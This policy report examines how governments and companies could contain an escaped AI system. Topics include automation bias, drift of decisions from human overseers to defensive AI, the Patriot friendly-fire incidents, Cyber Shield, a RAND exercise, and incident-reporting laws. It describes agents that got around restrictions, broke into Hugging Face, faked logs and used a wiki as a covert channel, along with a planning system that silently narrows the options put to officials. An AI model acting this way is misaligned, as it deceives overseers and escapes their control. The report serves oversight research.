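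A third country may refuse to consent in advance, but the United States can still settle its own position beforehand. Yamaguchi recommends working through different attacks and planning graduated responses to them, partly because a record of trying milder steps first would help to show that entering the server was the only option left. A president could decide now that American forces may delete a copy of an AI from a foreign server only if the copy threatens many lives, the host government has had a chance to act, and blocking has failed. The decision during an attack would still be dangerous, but it would take less time.

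If that decision is no, the defenders can still suspend the other two servers and clean the routers together. The third copy would lose its hiding places and most of its help, but it could rent new servers the same evening. The hosting companies would therefore have to recognise it when it tried to rent from them, and the response teams would have to keep sending the companies what they learned for as long as it kept trying.

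## Do goals drift from human overseers into the defensive AI?

A response team that has to send hosting companies new evidence every day, perhaps for years, will soon want an AI system to do it. The team's overseers, who have the authority and the duty to approve, refuse or stop the system's actions, would still sign each report. But once they stopped reading the reports, the system would in practice choose which customers lose their servers. Drift is this gradual shift of real decisions from overseers to AI systems while the overseers keep formal authority.

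Drexler forecasts that leaders will keep strategic decisions for themselves, but his forecast is mostly about whether they would choose to hand those decisions over. Through drift, the decisions can pass to the AI without anyone choosing to hand them over.

### Approving without checking

Suppose the power company's AI system is right about 99 percent of the actions it proposes. An analyst who approves everything without looking is then right 99 percent of the time. A careful colleague catches nine in ten of the bad proposals but wrongly rejects 2 percent of the good ones, and so is right only 97.9 percent of the time. A manager who judges the two by accuracy and speed will reward the first analyst, who never stops a bad proposal.

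Psychologists call it complacency when people check an automated system less than they should, and automation bias when they follow its advice over better evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the automated one competes for their attention. In a 1993 experiment led by Parasuraman, volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when its reliability kept changing.

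The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Making the machine less reliable does not solve the problem either. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring complacency, cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when a system failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

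Wrong advice can mislead experts too. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. In these experiments the researchers chose when the machine would fail, whereas an opponent will look for cases where it gives wrong answers with apparent confidence.

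Even an analyst who wants to check everything may not have time. If four analysts split the 3,840 actions an AI system proposes in eight hours, they have 30 seconds for each, perhaps enough to see which account the action would suspend and why. If the system proposes ten times as many, they have 3 seconds for each, barely enough to read the account's name, but the log would still show a human approval for every action.

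Even thirty seconds is optimistic, because it leaves no time for breaks. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours.

The company would need 40 analysts to get back to 30 seconds per action, so it would do better to reduce the number of decisions. If 95 percent of the 38,400 actions are minor and easy to undo, the system can carry them out under a rule that managers have approved in advance, and the analysts have a minute for each of the other 1,920. The NCSC's five factors could help managers sort the actions. If the AI system does the sorting, though, it also decides which actions people see.

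### Decisions made before anyone approves

An official who chooses among plans depends on which ones are offered. Suppose the coordination body's planning system learns from past choices that officials reject any plan that takes hospital equipment offline, and stops offering such plans. A year later, an attacker keeps returning through an old scanner. The official carefully compares three plans and picks the best one, but all three leave the scanner connected. Officials can guard against this by asking which plans the system dropped and why, or by writing down their own idea before they see the list.

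Thresholds are easier to overlook because they look technical. The power company's 0.2 percent threshold for suspending a contractor's account came from weighing a £2,000 false alarm against a £1 million intrusion. Suppose contractors complain, and the company tells its AI system to adjust the threshold to reduce false alarms. The system raises it to 2 percent. By the same formula, that threshold is right only if an intruder would do about £98,000 of damage. The company's defences now work as if a break-in mattered about a tenth as much as before, though nobody at the company decided that it did.

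People may also give the system more power after each scare. If an intruder uses an employee's account, which the contractor rule doesn't cover, managers extend the rule to employees. If another intruder returns soon after a four-hour suspension ends, they lengthen suspensions to a day. Managers have a reason to keep widening the rule, because they will be blamed if they refuse and the next attack exploits the gap, but are rarely blamed for the extra disruption a wider rule causes. If each scare increases the number of accounts covered by half, the rule will cover about five times as many accounts after four scares.

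A person signed each of these extensions. The six-month expiry date helps only if managers reconsider the whole rule when they renew it, including the parts they added in a panic.

### Losing the skill to work without it

An overseer who can no longer do the work is poorly placed to judge it. The best-known evidence on AI and loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system.

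*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. Given the statistical uncertainty, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review also notes that the study wasn't randomised, so a different mix of patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall.

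A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before they had AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while using it. After it was removed, their results did not differ significantly from their starting level when adjusted for differences between patients.

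These results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall of up to about five points, so a modest loss would fit both studies, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Several of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, too few to show much about any one of them.

Security analysts may lose more skill than these doctors. A doctor using AI still handles the instrument and watches the screen, while an analyst who approves an AI system's summary may stop reading the logs altogether. New analysts would be even worse off, because they usually learn by sorting routine alerts, which companies automate first. Nobody seems to have measured this loss in a security team. But a team can lose access to its AI when it needs it, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused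 to help.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The clearest military case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, according to SpaceNews, a battery locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery's radar. The following week, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

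The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of the Patriots' engagements. The batteries also shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles, so the percentage comes from only about 11 events, too few to give a reliable error rate. The army still considered the figure unacceptable and ordered a study of people's role in the failures.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that American commanders had expected heavy missile attacks, and that the batteries needed considerable autonomy to respond in time. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had been "trained to trust the system's software". The board thought this design suited heavy attacks. But the United States and its partners had 62 batteries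 in the region and shot down at most nine missiles, so most crews never faced the kind of attack that justified so much automation.

In the Tornado's case, the computer's criteria were badly chosen and the crew trusted it too much. The battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry thought the criteria for that category should have been much tighter, given what Iraq was known to have. It also found that crews learned to react quickly and engage early, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if this crew had held its fire. People had approved the criteria and the crew could have refused to shoot, but with only seconds to decide, it acted on the computer's classification.

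Commanders then took some authority back. They barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the army's researchers recommended giving operators effective control and re-examining how much expertise crews need. The second recommendation matters for cyber defence too, because people with a right to refuse need enough expertise to know when to use it.

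### Maven in the Iran war

A much larger case from 2026 is still in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, software company Palantir's targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

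Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

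A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that does not show how long anyone spent on each, because about 125 people working eight-hour shifts could have given every target an hour. Outdated intelligence could also have misled a careful reviewer without AI. To tell whether decisions had drifted to the software, investigators would need to know how long the reviewers looked at this target, whether they could see how old the information was, and what happened to the warnings. Amodei's statement describes who had formal authority, which stays the same when decisions drift to software.

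### Britain's Cyber Shield

Britain is planning to give defensive AI a good deal of authority openly. On 7 July 2026 the NCSC and the science and technology department set out Cyber Shield, a plan for a national defence in which "red" AI agents probe networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend them. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) describes six functions it would need:

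- agents reliable and explainable enough to change live systems safely
- separate agents that can cooperate securely, for one organisation or for the whole country
- automatic discovery and repair of vulnerabilities
- sharing of what agents learn, so that others can detect and contain the same threat
- scanning of Britain's critical internet addresses
- rapid national measures, such as blocking malicious domain names

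Much of the planned Cyber Shield does not exist yet. Automated scanning exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC conceded that some functions need significant research and gave no timeline. One practitioner asked Computer Weekly whether anyone would act on the results of a national scan or whether they would "disappear into the abyss".

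The four questions for locating a goal give a mixed answer:

| | What the plan provides | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the aim | Owners, government bodies or regulators set the agents' limits | Who prevails if they disagree |
| Remembers it | Agents share what they learn across organisations | Whether staff can read and correct the shared record |
| Notices failure, changes course | Red and blue agents, not necessarily with human help | Which changes need a person's approval |
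| Can call it off | Each organisation, for the agents on its own systems | Who can stop a national operation |

The third answer matters most. If a red agent finds a vulnerability, a blue agent fixes it and the red agent tries again, the pair can notice failure and change course without human involvement. People could keep this a bounded task by approving the kinds of repair in advance and ending each exercise at a set time. A pair that ran all year with its own memory would have a standing goal, regardless of who owned the network.

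Reports differ on the fourth answer. Computer Weekly describes agents that could run national operations on behalf of the UK or work under the authority of individual organisations. Infosecurity Magazine describes national operations under the control of individual organisations. If organisations had control, the hospital could pull its agents out of a joint clean-up halfway through, whereas if agents acted on behalf of the UK, the government's agents might change the hospital's systems against its wishes. Suppliers may hold some power too. RUSI, a defence think tank in London, expects many organisations, especially those without highly sensitive code, to rely at first on tools from frontier AI companies. In the long term, it sees avoiding dependence on them as a problem especially for government, defence and critical services.

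The plan would also widen the agents' authority over time. They would identify weaknesses first and progress towards automatic repair later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. The NCSC is much more cautious in its present guidance, which it wrote with international partners and which is summarised in a post that New Business republished. There it tells organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. An announced expansion is better than a series of hurried ones, because Parliament and the hospitals can debate it beforehand. They would still need to know what evidence the NCSC will require before the agents move from finding flaws to fixing them.

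### Could a whole society drift?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures in much the same way, without any AI system seizing power. It says these systems serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content, whereas one that lives on oil revenue can ignore them more.

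If AI does most of the work, the second reason weakens, and people have less to withhold when they object. Competition then pushes companies and governments to remove people from decisions, since those that don't will fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and stop this, arguing that each change makes the others harder to resist. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying against limits.

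The paper's account of the security services is the most relevant to defence. Police officers, spies and soldiers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do with them. Suppose a cyber agency replaces 36 of its 40 analysts with AI systems that do strictly bounded tasks. People still set the agency's goals, as the proposal requires, but far fewer people are in a position to object if a director starts targeting journalists with powers meant for use against rogue AI. Limiting AI systems to bounded tasks can keep them from acquiring aims of their own and still not prevent this concentration of power.

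Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies, organised against them or changed how they were used. The order that took the Patriots out of automatic mode is a small example of such a response.

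This is a fair criticism of treating the outcome as likely, but people have to see a problem before they can oppose it. Three deaths in less than two weeks made the Patriots' mistakes impossible to ignore. An AI system that gradually stopped flagging the intrusions hardest to resolve would cause no such visible harm, and the power company might even record a better year.

### Have defenders kept people in charge?

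Research on defensive AI gives some support to the optimists. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) classified 82 AI systems from the research literature by how much they do without human approval. Of the 47 built for attack, 39 could plan and carry out a whole task largely alone, compared with 5 of the 35 built for defence. The survey attributes the difference to a deliberate preference for explainable decisions and manageable risks rather than to a lack of ability. Where defensive systems could act, their designers usually restricted them to low-risk work such as handling alerts.

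So the pressure to automate has not eliminated human approval. One study in the survey also found that working security teams mostly used language models as assistants. But most of the 82 systems are research projects, and a company under attack may choose differently from a university laboratory. The 30 defensive systems that keep people involved also include five that only give advice, so they have no actions to approve.

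The survey classifies systems by the authority their designers gave them, so a system that waits for approval counts as supervised whether the analyst takes 30 seconds or 3 to decide. Telling these cases apart requires measuring what overseers do.

### How to measure drift

The power company could measure drift mostly from records it already keeps, but each figure needs a second check, because an improving AI system can produce the same numbers as a careless overseer:

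| Measure | Possible sign of drift | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate, the share of proposals that people refuse | It falls steadily | The AI system makes fewer mistakes | Plant some wrong proposals |
| Time per approval | Difficult cases take no longer than easy ones | Staff studied the case beforehand | Ask for the reasons behind a random sample |
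| Drills without the AI | The team finds less than it did last year | The drill was harder, or the staff are new | Use old cases of similar difficulty |
| Record of threshold changes | The AI system proposes them and people accept them unchanged | The proposals are good | Ask the approver what costs the new figure implies |
| Choice of plan | Nobody edits a plan or adds one | The lists are good | Have officials sketch a plan before they see the list |

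Planted proposals are probably the most informative. Suppose an auditor hides 20 wrong proposals among each month's real ones, and approving a planted one has no effect. If the analysts catch 18 in January and 9 in June, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, and the company knows that they have stopped checking properly. The planted proposals may also keep people alert. In the 1993 experiment, volunteers watched the automatic system much better when its reliability varied.

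Drills reduce a team's output more, because the team works without AI for half a day. The company could run one each quarter on an old intrusion whose full extent it knows. Each drill should include analysts hired since the company adopted the AI, who may never have learned to investigate without it.

The auditor shouldn't report to the managers who bought the system or set its targets. Managers also need to decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. If the analysts catch fewer than 14 of the 20 plants, for example, the company could limit how many actions the AI system may propose per shift until the figure recovers. This would delay the response to some real intrusions, so managers should set the limit before a scare makes any limit look too dangerous.

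## Which bodies could lead a defence against a rogue AI today?

The power company can at least say who runs its own defence. Nobody holds that position for an attack on several countries. Suppose that on Monday 14 December 2026 an AI system escapes from an American company during a test. By evening, copies of it are running on rented servers in Virginia, London, Frankfurt and Shanghai. One copy is inside the power company's network and another is inside a British hospital's. Each country has agencies that could do part of the work:

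| Body | Its part in the response | What it can compel | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | Helps victims, sends out warnings | Federal civilian agencies to secure their networks | Power over private companies, and staff |
| FBI (US) | Investigates | Searches and seizures, with a judge's approval | Authority on foreign soil |
| NSA (US) | Watches foreign networks, protects military and classified ones | Operators of those protected networks | General access to private American networks |
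| Cyber Command (US) | Acts on foreign machines | Its own forces | Clear legal grounds against an AI with no state behind it |
| CAISI, the AI standards centre (US) | Tests and studies the model | Nobody | A right to demand the model |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Helps victims, advises ministers | No private company | Power to order a disconnection |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests and studies the model | Nobody | A right to demand the model |
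| AI Office (EU) | Questions the developer | Documents, changes to a model, withdrawal from the EU market, fines | Police and response teams |
| National response teams (EU) | Help victims, share reports through an EU network | Varies by country | A common authority above them |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Directs the response inside China | Network operators | Trust between it and Western agencies |
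| FIRST (international) | Puts response teams in touch with one another | Nobody | Authority, and some countries' teams |

Under a 2016 US presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation of a major cyber incident, CISA leads the effort to help victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supports both. The directive covers any event that endangers computers, so it applies whether or not a person is behind the attack. But neither the FBI nor CISA outranks the other. If the FBI wanted to watch the Virginia server for another day and CISA wanted it shut off at once, White House staff would have to settle the disagreement.

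CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, would probably understand the model better than the other agencies would, but it relies on agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The developer would know most, and it might be the only party able to switch off copies on its own machines, as OpenAI was in July.

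British ministers could go further than their cyber agencies. A 2004 law lets them make emergency regulations, lasting up to 30 days, when an event threatens serious harm to things like the health service or the energy supply. The EU's AI Office can force a developer to withdraw a model from sale. This would not stop a copy that had already escaped to a server in, say, Frankfurt, so German police would have to deal with that server.

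China has the least targeted power, because its authorities can restrict network traffic across a whole area with approval from the State Council, the country's cabinet. They could probably isolate the Shanghai server the same day if someone warned them about it and they believed the warning.

FIRST, the forum of incident response teams founded after the early internet worms, could pass that warning on within minutes if the right people knew each other. It can't make anyone act, and its membership has gaps. In 2022 it suspended its Russian and Belarusian teams after the invasion of Ukraine.

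### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

The research organisation RAND has rehearsed a crisis like this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

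In the first half, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles by striking self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents carried out the attacks on their own. The agents have spread around the world, are taking over factories, and don't communicate.

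Participants first got stuck on who had launched the attack, because the best responses to different culprits ruled each other out. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted forces ready to pre-empt a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

Participants did find some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might control. But nobody knew what to switch off, and participants doubted that the government could shut down robots and control systems on a large scale. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, so they fell back on the homeland security department's general list of critical sectors.

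Participants were just as unsure how to fight the AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. In the two runs where participants discussed the public's role, some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. They did not reach agreement in either run.

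Some of this indecision came from the format, since participants had no time to prepare and no staff to find answers for them. All of them played Americans, so the exercise offers little evidence of how Beijing would have reacted to a call. But the scenario was generous in giving participants a firm answer about the culprit after a week, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

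According to Girven, the whole RAND series comprises 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. It has trained hundreds of people to think about such a crisis, which may prove as useful as the reports. But training senior decision-makers doesn't give the power company a list of machines to unplug.

### Government plans since 2025

Governments have written parts of a plan. In January 2025, CISA published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CISA to add AI to its general incident response playbooks and for a new centre where companies would share information about AI threats. According to CGTN (2026), President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in June 2026 to form a voluntary clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws.

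In June 2025, the EU adopted a blueprint for large cyber crises that sets out how national teams, ministers and EU bodies should work together. China's national emergency plan of the same year lists AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks.

These documents mostly cover who talks to whom. Knowing this would help in the December scenario, but RAND's participants had everyone they needed in one room and still lacked a shutdown plan. For such a plan to work, somebody has to go through the power company's equipment beforehand, decide which parts can run by hand, and test whether they do.

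Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. Trusted systems for sharing incidents ranked second in importance, and shared response playbooks ranked third in value for money. Several of the people who ran the study disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, though these two items mostly call for work by governments and AI developers. Similarly, several of GAO's experts named poor data sharing and fragmented regulation as main obstacles.

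### Who would have to be told?

On the evening of 14 December, the developer may be the only one who knows that its system has escaped. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a general limit of 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

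Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that both laws define such an incident identically, as does a similar law in Illinois. There are four kinds:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
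- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under further conditions.

The threshold of 50 deaths applies only to catastrophic risks, though news reports have often applied it to every rule. The rules for stolen weights and loss of control still apply only if somebody is hurt. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the rule on deception could have applied.

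That rule has three conditions, and in July 2026 Arnold and Llerena, lawyers at the think tank LawAI, doubted that the attack met all of them. First, the model must have used deception against its developer. OpenAI's agents had got around its restrictions, but they might only have been using every available means to finish their task. Second, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to bring it out. This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. Third, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial harm and came nowhere near causing mass casualties.

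California agreed that no report was due. A senior official at the emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators reported that agents had faked some records of their own actions. This strengthens the evidence of deception, but it doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had risen.

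A report under SB 53 could also have come too late to help. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so its deadline would have been 4 August, 24 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In the December scenario, the developer might not have to tell California about the copy in the power company until a blackout injured someone.

Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover surprising incidents before anyone is hurt, with a short notice first and a full report later. The emergency office replies that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair concern about paperwork, but a short notice takes little work, and models escape rarely enough that requiring one is reasonable. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

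OpenAI disclosed July's Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack might not qualify, so the law may not have required OpenAI to disclose it.

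The phrase "without undue delay" is also open to interpretation. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a disused German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and has since reported it to the EU, but a European Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

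In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with incident-reporting rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Since November 2025, Chinese operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within one hour, while California's normal deadline is 15 days. But the Chinese reports go to Chinese authorities, and they are of little use to the British hospital unless those authorities share them abroad.

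### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, including for unintended access to other people's systems. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

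The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
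| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The accord targets a real weakness, as OpenAI's handling of its own warnings before the July attack showed. An auditor who asked what happened to each alert might have caught the problem. But the commitments are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

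The reports also go to the company's board. The published commitments don't require anyone to tell CISA, the FBI or a victim about an escape. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out many of the servers an escaped copy might run on, haven't signed them. The task force could become a natural place to coordinate a response, because the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it and all six companies already meet with it. But its public work so far has been about preventing incidents.

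### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Trahan co-sponsored in July, aimed to replace differing state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

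The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others. The evaluators would matter most in a case like July's, because approval before release cannot stop a model from escaping during internal testing. An on-site evaluator could have told CISA about the first alert in June. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if it passed in January, they would not take effect before mid-2028.

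The bills would give the United States a regulator that could demand facts about a model, which CAISI can't do now. They would not by themselves establish who commands the response once a model has escaped.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law.

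The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there could reach all four places where the escaped AI is running. The part on disclosure would help a defence most. If members agreed to warn one another within a few hours of an escape, the Chinese authorities would hear about the Shanghai server through a channel they had helped to design. RAND's participants wanted a channel with China for this purpose. But G20 agreements usually aren't binding, the compact doesn't yet have a text, and a government might hesitate to admit that one of its leading companies had lost control of a model.

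### One lead agency or a network of equals?

The first argument for a single leader is that some decisions exclude each other. A network can't treat the same attack both as an act of war by China and as a reason to ask for China's help. Someone also has to set the time when four countries switch off four servers together. And when many agencies receive the same warning, each can assume that another is dealing with it, as happened with the CIA's cables about Mihdhar.

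Supporters of a network can point out that legal power is national. American officials can't order a search in Frankfurt, and the Chinese government won't take instructions from the American one. A single leader can also be wrong, overloaded or unavailable. CISA is the obvious American candidate to coordinate the victims' defence, but it is still rebuilding after its staff cuts. An AI that broke into the leader's communications could learn the whole plan, whereas one that broke into a network member's communications might learn only that member's part.

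The country where the AI was built is the natural leader because it has the most power over the developer, but it also has a conflict of interest. Its government may want to protect the company or hide how the AI escaped. If the US government led the response to an American AI, the British and Chinese governments would have reason to wonder whether they were being told everything.

These arguments support having a clear leader within each country and a coordinator with limited powers between countries. Governments could agree now that the country where the AI was built deals with the developer, while another country's response team coordinates, keeping the shared case file and setting the timetable. That team could call for a joint shutdown at a set time but could not access anyone's machines. Each government would carry out the shutdown on its own territory or refuse, and any refusal would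 at least be on record before the shutdown was due.

The coordinator would need a deputy in a different country, on separate communications, who takes over after a few hours of silence.

In the December scenario, the FBI and CISA would press the developer for everything it knew about the model, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept the case file. Officials could appoint the Centre quickly because its staff already work closely with the Americans, but those ties make it a poor choice for winning China's confidence. Singapore might be more acceptable to both the US and China, though its team would have to learn the case from the beginning. No existing agreement names a coordinator, so on 14 December officials would have to choose one while copies of the model were still spreading.
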